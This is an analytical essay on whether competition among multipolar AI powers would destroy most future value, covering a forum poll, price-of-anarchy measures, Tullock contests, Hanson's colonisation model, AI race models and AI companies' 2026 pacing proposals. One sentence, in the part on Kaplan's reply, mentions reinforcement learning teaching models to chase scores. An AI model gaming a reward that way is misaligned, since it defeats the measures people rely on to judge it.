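# How much value competing AI powers would lose, and whether AI negotiators could recover it

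## What is being asked, and how the lost share is measured

In writing about AI's long-term effects, a multipolar world is one in which several independent powers hold advanced AI and none can overrule the rest. The powers might be states, companies or AI systems with goals of their own. In a unipolar world, one decision-making body can settle all major questions. Much of the disagreement over which would be better concerns competition. Rival powers may spend resources on weapons instead of something good, or drive each other toward a future that none of them would have picked. The questions here are how much value a multipolar world would lose in this way, and whether AI systems that bargain on the powers' behalf could recover it.

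The idea of a unipolar world owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Even a single moral code would count if enough agents followed it and enforced it on each other.

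This breadth makes the two kinds of world harder to distinguish. If rival powers signed a treaty complete and well enforced enough to settle every major question between them, they would form a singleton on Bostrom's definition, even though each kept its own government and aims.

Bostrom's case for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might be unable to solve, such as arms races, which are costly even without a war, and a race to colonise space that uses up the resources the competitors want. The case against is that everything depends on one power. When one state among many goes bad, its neighbours can overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better model, but a bad singleton has no neighbours to do this. "Unipolar" therefore means that a single power makes the decisions, whether or not they are good.

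### The June 2026 poll

On 16 June 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) put seven statements to a vote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The three work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. CaML was planning its research and wanted to know where opinion divided. The last statement was a blunt version of the worry: "Multipolar worlds will compete away >90% of net value that would otherwise be preserved."

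One commenter, Pip Foweraker, objected to the word "will" because it is not the same as "could", and poor multipolar outcomes are not bound to happen. Tidmarsh explained that people have very different intuitions about "could", so the authors chose "will" to make the voting scale measure probability. Full agreement means "definitely true", and 30% disagreement means "probably not". A vote therefore shows how likely the voter thinks a loss above 90% is, not how large a loss they expect. Someone certain that multipolar worlds lose 85% of their value should fully disagree.

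The other comments contain most of the later argument in brief. Ozzie Gooen thought that halfway-reasonable powers could have smart AIs negotiate for them. Gooen expected humanity to settle on something that loses 90% of the value of Gooen's own optimal solution, but attributed this to values, not the number of powers. Paolo Bova pointed to models of AI races, most of which suggest that strategic behaviour destroys most future value, at least in the worst cases. Bova thought sophisticated AI systems might set up ways to coordinate, but leaned toward expecting them to do worse than governments. Dawn Drescher voted for maximum agreement and called even that an understatement, because multipolar worlds make astronomical suffering much more likely and such suffering is far worse than a loss of value. Drescher added that the word "will" implied a higher probability than Drescher gives to suffering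 on that scale.

CaML's published results do not show how the June vote went, because they cover a second round, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, whose fifteen statements do not include the one about multipolar worlds. Two of CaML's caveats about that round also apply to the June poll: people read key terms differently, and a vote in the middle of the scale might mean a considered 50% or no idea at all. The voters were also self-selected, from the Effective Altruism Forum and from LessWrong, a discussion site with many of the same readers, where CaML posted the same seven statements for voting in the comments. The poll therefore measures opinion in one community and is little evidence about what rival powers would do.

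### A formula for the loss

To say that a world loses 90% of its value, one needs something to compare it with. The natural choice is the coordinated optimum: the best outcome that the same resources could produce if all actors followed one plan, judged by a stated set of values. The lost share is then

lost share = 1 − (value of the actual outcome ÷ value of the coordinated optimum).

A lost share above 90% means that the actual outcome is worth less than a tenth of the optimum.

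Game theorists have long used a close relative of this ratio, the price of anarchy. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, define it as the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that a central planner could reach. An equilibrium is a state in which no player can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The worst-case loss is limited in some simple settings, such as markets in which AI agents bid for a single item and the winner pays their own bid. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) applies a known result to show that every equilibrium in these markets keeps at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible welfare, so strategic bidding destroys at most 37%. The loss in the poll statement is more than twice as large. But an auction has fixed rules and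 somebody to enforce payment, and bidders cannot attack each other, so the 37% gives only a sense of scale.

Like Bova's claim about race models, the price of anarchy describes the worst case, whereas the poll was about what will happen. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) pairs it with the price of stability, which compares the optimum with the best equilibrium. The gap between the two is what a well-meaning coordinator could recover by steering everyone from the worst equilibrium to the best, without changing what anyone wants. The price of anarchy can also overstate or understate the actual loss, depending on how players learn. For congestion games, in which players share roads or similar resources, Piliouras and colleagues prove that the worst equilibria behind the standard bounds are unstable, so players who learn by trial and adjustment almost never settle there.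 They also prove that in large populations, players following some ordinary learning rules never settle, and can then do far worse on average than at any equilibrium.

A more basic difficulty with any ratio of this kind is where to put zero. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from traffic. All drivers must cross the same access road before they choose between two routes. If the access road gets longer, everyone's travel time rises by the same amount and nobody changes route, but the measured inefficiency falls because the ratio of actual travel time to the best possible travel time moves closer to 1.

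*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines a scale for the value of the long-term future, on which human extinction with no worthwhile successor is 0 and a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. It values other futures by comparing them with gambles. For example, a future is worth 0.1 if the evaluator would be equally happy with that future for certain or with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

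On this scale, the poll statement is rather demanding. If the optimum is the best feasible future, anyone who believes that a multipolar world loses more than 90% of the optimum's value must prefer a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the optimum to the certainty of a multipolar world. Some people do hold this view on reflection, but many voters probably had something looser in mind.

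The lost share also depends heavily on the evaluator's values. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people who stay within our solar system. In an illustrative table, they score it at 0.8, a lost share of 20%, if values are bounded, meaning that added resources matter less and less up to a ceiling. They score it at 0.0001, a lost share of 99.99%, if values are linear, meaning that twice the resources, well used, are always twice as good. The second score is so low because nearly all the galaxies within reach go unused. Neither evaluation requires a belief that morality is objective. MacAskill (2025) notes in *Better Futures* that a person who doubts that there is a correct moral view can read the phrase as the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection.

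### Two blocs

The lost share combines two things, which an invented example helps to separate. Blocs A and B hold 50 units of resources each. Each bloc values a unit used in its own way at 1 and a unit used in the other's way at 0.1. In open rivalry, each spends 40 units on arms and has 10 left. By A's values, A's remaining units are worth 10 and B's are worth 1, for a total of 11. If the blocs instead divide the resources peacefully and spend nothing on arms, A's units are worth 50 by A's values and B's are worth 5, for a total of 55.

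| Outcome | Value by A's lights | Value by B's lights |
|---|---|---|
| Open rivalry | 11 | 11 |
| Peaceful division | 55 | 55 |
| Rule by A | 100 | 10 |
| Rule by B | 10 | 100 |

By A's values, the best outcome is rule by A, which scores 100, and rivalry falls 89 points short of it. A peace agreement recovers 44 of those points. This part of the loss is called waste, meaning that all parties could benefit by avoiding it. The other 45 points, called mismatch, stay lost after the agreement because B uses half the resources for things that A barely values. Better negotiation cannot recover them as long as B keeps its half and its values.

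Economists call an outcome Pareto-efficient when no party can be made better off without making another worse off. Rivalry is inefficient because peace would give each bloc five times as much. Any split of the 100 units is efficient if none are burned, including peaceful division, rule by A and rule by B. The two blocs' valuations then always add up to 110. Efficient agreements between AI negotiators would therefore prevent waste, but efficiency doesn't determine who gets what, and an efficient world may still be a poor one by a given evaluator's values.

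How much each side can demand depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Here it is 11 for each bloc. B would get only 10 under A's rule, so it slightly prefers rivalry to surrender. B would gain from any deal worth more than 11 to it, so a very hard bargainer on A's side could in principle push for almost 99. An even split is the natural result when the two sides are equally placed. One standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Each side gains 44 from an even split, for a product of 1,936. A 60–40 division in A's favour would give A 64 and B 46, so their gains would be 53 and 35 and the product only 1,855.

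The figures of 44 and 45 therefore assume an even split. Under the 60–40 division, A recovers 53 points and still loses 36, although the blocs save the same resources from waste. If the terms of a deal are uncertain, it is also uncertain how much of any one party's loss is due to waste and how much to mismatch.

### What to compare a multipolar world with

The poll's phrase "would otherwise be preserved" does not specify the alternative, and the choice makes a large difference in the example. Rivalry loses 89% of the value of A's ideal plan. Compared with the even split that both blocs would accept, it loses 1 − 11/55, or 80%, which is the fraction of resources that went into arms. A voter with the two blocs in mind would have to reject the poll statement under either comparison. If each bloc spent one more unit on arms, rivalry would be worth 9.9 to A. The loss would then pass 90% against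 A's ideal plan but rise only to 82% against the even split.

One could also compare rivalry with a more realistic unipolar world, in which A is not guaranteed to rule. A fair coin toss over who rules is worth 55 to A, half of 100 plus half of 10. That is no better than peaceful division, even assuming that no value is lost in the toss itself. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force while others hold significant power could be risky and bring large losses. If A is certain that B would win, the unipolar benchmark drops to 10 and the lost share of rivalry is minus 10%, because by A's values even the arms race is slightly better than B's rule. If A has a probability p of ruling, the unipolar world is worth 10 + 90p to A, which is better than rivalry when p exceeds about 1% but better than peaceful division only when p exceeds one half.

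The choice of baseline matters outside toy examples too, as MacAskill's own estimate shows. He holds something close to the view that, if humanity survives this century, the expected future is less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. That estimate covers surviving futures with any number of powers, so anyone who shares it expects a loss above 90% before considering competition. If, for illustration, the best feasible future is worth 1, a realistic unipolar world 0.08, and a multipolar one 0.06, then the multipolar world loses 94% of the best feasible value, but competition removes only a quarter of the value the unipolar world would have had.

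The ideal plan is thus a poor benchmark for a claim about competition, because using it attributes every shortfall to competition, including those that would also occur under a single ruler. Comparing the outcome with an agreement that all parties would accept measures only what bargaining could recover. For someone deciding whether to favour a unipolar world, the relevant comparison is with the average outcome under the rulers who might plausibly emerge, weighted by how likely each is, minus the value lost in getting there.

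### Outcomes worse than nothing

All of this assumes that outcomes have positive value. Drescher commented on futures that are worse than extinction, for instance because they contain vast suffering. Some writers expect threats between rival powers to cause such suffering. Tidmarsh conceded that these risks "break the scale" and that the authors had found no simple way to deal with them.

The lost share is misleading when a future is worth less than zero. In the same illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill put the worst feasible future at −1 on two of their three views, and at −10,000 on a view that caps how good a future can be but not how bad. The formula then gives lost shares of 200% and 1,000,100%. Both count as "more than 90%", as does the loss in a future worth 0.09 that contains nothing terrible. The formula is even more misleading if the benchmark is below zero. If a realistic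 unipolar world would be worth −10 and a multipolar one −20, the lost share is −100%, which looks like a gain although the multipolar world is twice as bad.

Voting by probability makes the problem worse. A forecaster might give a multipolar world a 99% chance of being worth 0.95 and a 1% chance of being worth −10,000. This forecaster thinks a loss above 90% is very unlikely, so they should vote for almost complete disagreement with the poll statement. But the expected value of that world is about −99, far below extinction. A second forecaster, certain that the world will be worth 0.05, should vote for full agreement even though they expect a much better result.

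As a partial fix, Shilov and colleagues propose counting gains from the point at which the parties would walk away, instead of from an arbitrary zero. In the two-bloc example, a clumsy peace worth 33 to A would then capture half of the available gains, 22 points out of 44, and adding a constant to every outcome would not change that share. But the method requires every outcome to be better than walking away, and a war, or a threat that one side carries out because the other did not give in, can leave both parties below that point. For such cases it is safer to replace the single percentage with the lost share among outcomes better than extinction, and to report separately how probable and how bad the outcomes worse than extinction are.

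## The view that rivals would waste most of the value

The example above assumed that the two blocs spent 80% of their resources on arms. The case for expecting waste on that scale rests on models in which rivals choose how much to spend on competing. They can waste resources even if none of them is stupid or malicious, because they all want the same thing and each finds it worthwhile to give up resources for a better chance of getting it.

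### The Tullock contest

The standard model of such a struggle is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. N equal rivals compete for a prize worth Q. Each chooses how much effort to spend, and none of them gets that effort back, including the winner. A rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

If a rival spends x and the others together spend Y, its expected gain is

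Q × x ÷ (x + Y) − x.

A little more effort raises its chance of winning at the rate Y ÷ (x + Y)². The rival keeps adding effort until the extra chance is worth no more than it costs, which happens when

Q × Y ÷ (x + Y)² = 1.

Because the rivals are equal, they all spend the same amount in equilibrium, and Y = (N − 1)x. Each therefore spends Q(N − 1) ÷ N², and all of them together spend

total effort = Q × (N − 1) ÷ N.

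Two rivals together spend half the prize's value competing for it, five spend 80% and ten spend 90%. Each of the ten spends 0.09Q for a one-in-ten chance of winning Q, so its expected net gain is 0.01Q. If the ten drew lots instead and spent nothing, each could expect ten times as much, 0.1Q. The whole loss is waste in the sense used earlier, since every rival would gain by avoiding it. But a bare promise to spend nothing would not hold, because if nine rivals kept it, the tenth could win the whole prize with the smallest effort.

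*Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson et al., 2022) discusses share contests, in which contestants divide the prize between them. If each contestant's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort, the calculation above is unchanged, so it applies to powers dividing territory as well as powers fighting for sole control.

### How far the 90% depends on the assumptions

Fewer than ten rivals can also waste most of the prize. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* gives a more general form of the game, in which each rival's chance of winning depends on its effort raised to a power R. When R is high, a small lead in effort brings a large lead in the odds. The same derivation gives total effort of R(N − 1) ÷ N times the prize, provided that the rivals at least break even. Two rivals waste 25% of the prize at R = 0.5, 90% at R = 1.8 and all of it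 at R = 2. Some early writers suspected that at still higher values of R the rivals' total effort would be worth more than the prize. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, proved that this cannot happen on average in any equilibrium, because the rivals then randomise their effort and sometimes make little.

Rivals waste less when they are unequal in strength. Suppose that one of two rivals gets *a* times as much out of each unit of effort as the other, with R again set to 1. Together they waste 2*a* ÷ (1 + *a*)² of the prize, which is 32% if *a* is 4 and less than 17% if *a* is 10. The stronger side has little reason to try hard because the weaker side has little reason to try at all. A world with one clear leader and several stragglers would therefore waste much less than a world of equals.

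The model also treats all effort as waste, although rivalry between AI companies produces medicines and software. These benefits reduce the loss only if they go to someone other than the rival whose effort produced them. If half of every unit spent helps the world at large, ten rivals lose 45% of the prize instead of 90%. If that half instead returns to the rival that spent it, each rival spends twice as much, because it loses only half of each unit, and the net loss is still 90%.

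A further assumption is that rivals judge their chances correctly. *Overconfidence in Tullock contests* (2025) examines players who overestimate what their effort achieves. With two rivals, any overconfidence reduces spending, because each thinks it can win with less effort, but with many rivals, moderate overconfidence increases spending. If ten rivals each believe that their own effort counts double, their total spending in equilibrium is 149% of the prize, so they would be better off if the prize had never existed. In a laboratory test of the basic two-player contest by Millner and Pratt (1989), players spent 56% of the prize on average, while the theory predicts 50%.

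Contracts change the result most, because rivals who can enforce an agreement can share the prize without spending anything to compete for it. Even a partial agreement greatly reduces the loss. If ten rivals cap their effort at a tenth of the equilibrium level, they lose 9% of the prize. Whether capable negotiators would reach such agreements is a separate question, and so is war, which theorists usually treat as a failure of bargaining.

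Rivals also cannot use up resources they do not yet have, and for the long-term future this limit may matter more than anything else in the model. If two powers own one unit each today and compete for a future worth a million units, an arms race can consume at most two units before one of them wins. To lose 90% of the future, they must either keep wasting the prize as they collect it, as in Robin Hanson's model of space colonisation, or gamble with it, as in the AI race models.

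### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked how colonists would behave at the front of a wave of interstellar settlement that had been spreading for a very long time. The colonists send out "seeds", which land at an "oasis" such as a star, grow a colony there and launch more seeds. An oasis belongs to whoever lands first, because claims to empty stars are hard to enforce against ships that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonies act independently, and their values vary.

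The number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found is

G = R ÷ (C × A),

where R now stands for the resources the colony has built up, C is the cost of launching one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. Suppose that colonies at the front each found two others. One of them could then launch earlier, or send its seeds farther, and found only slightly more than one. Its line would still grow, and it would pull ahead of the rest. The descendants of this colony would become the new front, where the same opportunity would arise again. The process stops only when G has fallen to 1. At a stable front, a colony may launch a million seeds, but on average only one survives to settle a new oasis.

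The colony has used everything else it produced to reach the next star sooner. The colonists also devote many resources to making seeds tough enough to survive the trip. Hanson calculates that if seeds face a constant risk per unit of distance, a million seeds that are twice as tough are worth as much as a trillion plain ones. Colonists at the front would therefore use up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

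Travelling faster also uses much more energy. Going from 90% to 99% of the speed of light takes nearly five times the kinetic energy for 10% more speed. If only one of two neighbours spends the extra energy, it reaches the contested stars first. If both do, they divide the stars as before and have less energy left to use. This can happen even if neither values speed for its own sake, although some competitors might, and selection would favour them.

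Hanson compares the colonization front to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The colonists take whatever supports rapid growth and move on. They have no time for projects whose benefits come slowly, such as collecting most of a star's light or extracting its mass. Few stay far behind the front, and those who do are in a hurry to catch up. Some oases are never settled. Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see so many resources and no sign of anyone using them. In his model, the wave of colonists passes through and leaves most resources unused.

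This argument supports a loss above 90% less strongly than the title suggests. Hanson does not calculate what share of all resources the colonists burn. If most of a galaxy's value lies in starlight that people could use over billions of years, the colonists' burning leaves most of that value in place, and the loss depends on whether anybody later returns to use it. Hanson mentions slower waves of colonists with different preferences but does not model them. A second wave from the same origin that travels at less than 79% of the first wave's speed covers less than half the volume. Patient settlers might recover much of what the front ignored, or far less if stragglers with the front's priorities kept stripping it. Hanson also leaves for later research how property rights and coordination would work behind the front.

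Two objections concern how strong the pressure would be. In 1998, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that regions would concentrate their resources on their borders and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson (1998), in the email *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but conceded that it would take a model to find out. *Space races* raises the second objection, that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, which gives selection many generations to work on. If settlers can instead cross vast distances in one flight, there are few generations and the settlers need only limited resources, though competitors might still rush.

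Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Selection rewards the fastest colonists only if nothing stops them from leaving, so powers could avoid the race by agreeing on rules for expansion before the first ships leave. Those rules would still have to bind their descendants many light years away.

### Racing to the precipice

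Most of the race models that Bova cited in the poll discussion deal with a much earlier danger. In these models, the whole future is at stake while AI is still being developed, so the budget problem does not arise. In the best-known one, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and a team can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions.

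Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Going from total safety to no precautions adds one point to a team's score, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 0.2, capabilities differ by at most 0.2 points, and the winner depends almost entirely on the teams' safety levels. If μ is 5, differences in capability usually matter more.

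A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because a rival's AI would be equally safe, so the gain is ε × s × e ÷ μ. The cost is an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The two are equal when

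s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or at total safety if that figure is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

When skill matters as much as enmity (μ = e), this probability is (n − 1) ÷ n, the same as the share of the prize that rivals waste in the Tullock contest. The risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 90% with ten. This loss is also pure waste, because if all the teams agreed on total safety, each would still have a 1/n chance of winning and none would cause a disaster.

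### Why more information can raise the danger

When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes risks because it knows it cannot win otherwise. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses safety x ÷ (e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, but if all the teams are weak, even the winner chooses a low level of safety.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team must drop to s − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is worth no more than giving up when s is at most Δ/e, so the leader is secure up to that safety level. A leader with a large gap can therefore be careful without being overtaken, while one that knows its gap is small will take almost no precautions.

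The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following probabilities of disaster when enmity is at its maximum, e = 1:

| Teams | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
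| 10 | 5 | 50% | 55% | 58% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but it can be higher when each team knows only its own capability than when everything is public. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 56% in the first case and 42% in the second. Adding teams can also lower the risk. At the same enmity, if μ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because it becomes less likely that all of them are weak.

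A loss of 90% is therefore possible but requires rather extreme settings. With two teams at maximum enmity, μ has to be below 0.2 if nobody knows any team's capability and below 0.3 if teams have such information. At those values, success depends almost entirely on recklessness rather than skill. Ten equally placed teams reach a 90% loss at μ = 1, but Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes frontier progress in 2026 as dominated by two American companies. Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, so the table shows how the risk varies and is not a forecast.

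This may also not be a model of a multipolar world. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful, so the winner may well rule alone. The disaster risk then comes from racing to create a unipolar world. Anyone who dislikes multipolar worlds because of this model should equally dislike an unregulated race to end them. The model does apply to a lasting multipolar world if its powers keep racing for one dangerous technology after another, since even moderate risks add up. With a 20% risk per race, the chance of avoiding disaster through eleven races is less than 9%.

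### Later race models

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) models a population of AI developers who copy whichever strategy has been most successful. Safe developers take precautions. Unsafe ones move k times as fast but lose everything with probability p. The main finding is that the length of the race matters. When developers can reach supremacy soon, those who ignore safety win, and under some conditions this leaves society worse off. Under other conditions, private and public interests do not conflict in the model, and in long races encouraging risk-taking could even be better.

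One can work out the greatest possible loss in the simplest case, with two teams, a short race and a large prize. Two safe teams each expect half a prize per unit of time. An unsafe team always beats a safe one, so it expects (1 − p)k against a safe team, which gets nothing, and half of that against another unsafe team. If teams meet both kinds equally often, recklessness spreads only when (1 − p)k is greater than one third. A pair of unsafe teams earns (1 − p)k times as much as a safe pair, so a race in which recklessness spreads can destroy at most two thirds of the value, by the developers' own measure.

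An outside evaluator may value speed less than the developers do. If arriving early is worth nothing, the loss is p, and recklessness can persist until p reaches 1 − 1 ÷ (3k). This limit exceeds 90% only if cutting corners makes a team more than 3.3 times as fast. At 1.5 times the speed, the limit is 78%, which is still a terrible loss.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers that divide their spending between safety and performance, and compute the equilibria numerically. When the developers are alike, more expensive computing power makes the race safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily low. As in the Tullock contest, a dominant competitor does not need to compete as hard. But subsidising a developer that is only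 somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes things worse.

These results support Bova's claim only for the worst cases. Races can destroy most of the value even when the disaster would also harm the racers. But the predicted loss ranges from nothing to nearly everything, depending on quantities that nobody has estimated well. The models also mostly exclude the agreements that rivals would want most.

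### What the companies did in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the companies themselves were describing their situation in much the same terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. In a letter reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

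Yet some companies did slow down alone. In September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the race model, a team at its equilibrium level of safety can only lose by adding more, so either these companies were below that level or the model leaves out some of their reasons.

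One possible reason is that caution can attract recruits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals become much more interested in the practice once candidates tell them so. Investors did not seem to mind caution either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. A single day's trading has many causes, but a rise would be surprising if markets severely punished any company that slowed down.

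The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. It also measures only the delay to capabilities, whereas Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to improve security and alignment, which might reduce risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

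Amodei also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. If Anthropic kept this up throughout a rapid takeoff, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends for legislation, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so no American company could slow down for that long alone.

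This is roughly what the race models predict. Companies take some precautions that barely set them back, but larger precautions have to wait for an agreement. OpenAI sought one on 30 November, when it proposed that developers adopt shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. It cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes OpenAI's leaders as wanting an ecosystem in which many companies succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". If they mean it, their enmity is well below the maximum assumed in the table.

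An agreement of this kind needs a measure that every party accepts. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity, or lower "pretraining loss", means better prediction. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

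The main difficulty with a limit based on pretraining loss is that developers can later make a model much more capable without changing that loss, through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scores of 127 and 149 on an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, so the limit would have stopped it before the more capable o3. In terms of the Tullock contest, competitors respond to a cap on one kind of effort by putting more into another. Kaplan fears that developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores. Kaplan's alternative combines several measures, including capability tests after training, embedded outside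 auditors and waiting periods.

Publishing such figures also carries a risk. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss curve shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge makes a close race between hostile teams more dangerous. But the model leaves out other uses of that knowledge. Rivals who hope to limit a race must be able to check on each other, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust. The same tension between secrecy and trust affects embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised them employee-like access, but thezvi reports that the companies have not fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

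The existing commitments are also weak. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Trump called it "morally binding", rather than legally enforceable. Pachocki's proposal did not name a first limit or a date for one. Governments agreed even less. According to Alberto, Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping dismissed the call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook".

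## The view that competition rewards the wrong values

Rival AI companies would gain from an agreement to slow down because none of them wants a race for its own sake. But even if rivals signed and kept every agreement that would benefit them all, competition would still affect which values guide the use of the most resources, and these might be values that almost nobody shares today. In the two-bloc example, B held half the resources, and A lost 45 points to mismatch. If B's values help it grow faster than A, B's share will rise above half, and A's loss will grow even if neither side wastes anything.

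The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk about this problem in July 2025 and discussed it in *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview on the ForeCast podcast. He observes that power wins competitions and that power is different from goodness, which for him includes things like joy, love, beauty and consciousness. A company under pressure may give its staff only as much holiday as keeps them productive. If it could use digital minds that never need a holiday, it would give none. Competition could eliminate consciousness too, if unconscious workers turned out to be cheaper.

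### Two older essays

Bostrom raised this worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined human minds, copied into computers, handing over more and more of their thinking to standard modules that do it better. If those modules are not conscious, the result could be an advanced and very productive civilisation in which nobody is able to enjoy anything. Bostrom argued that under some conditions only worldwide control of evolution could prevent this, by changing which kinds of agent do well.

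The blogger Scott Alexander popularized the idea in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is his name for whatever pushes competitors to sacrifice what they value. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, where each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month and a filter costs $300 a month. All the owners are better off if everyone runs a filter, but any owner who switches theirs off saves $300 a month and loses $1. In another, rats on an island have time for art until they fill the island. From then on, rats that give up art to find more food outbreed the rest.

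Carlsmith thinks the essay does not adequately separate two problems. The fish farmers have what he calls a negative-sum problem, which is waste in the sense used earlier. They all want clean water, so an enforceable rule requiring filters would help every one of them. If the rats all loved art, they could solve their problem the same way, by agreeing to limit births. But if one family cares only about having as many descendants as possible, a limit would deny it the one thing it wants. That family has no reason to agree, and its share of the island will grow.

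### Who does the work and whose values direct it

Carlsmith breaks up the common question of whether humans can compete with AI by distinguishing labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Today one person often fills all three roles, working for their own benefit and in line with their own values.

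Carlsmith expects human labour to earn only a small share of income once AI systems can do everything better than humans, unless somebody heavily restricts competition. Human values could still do well, because AI systems could work for people as the guard works for the parents. An AI might earn money for its owner and defend the owner's property, while the owner spends the money on a pleasant life that gives no competitive advantage.

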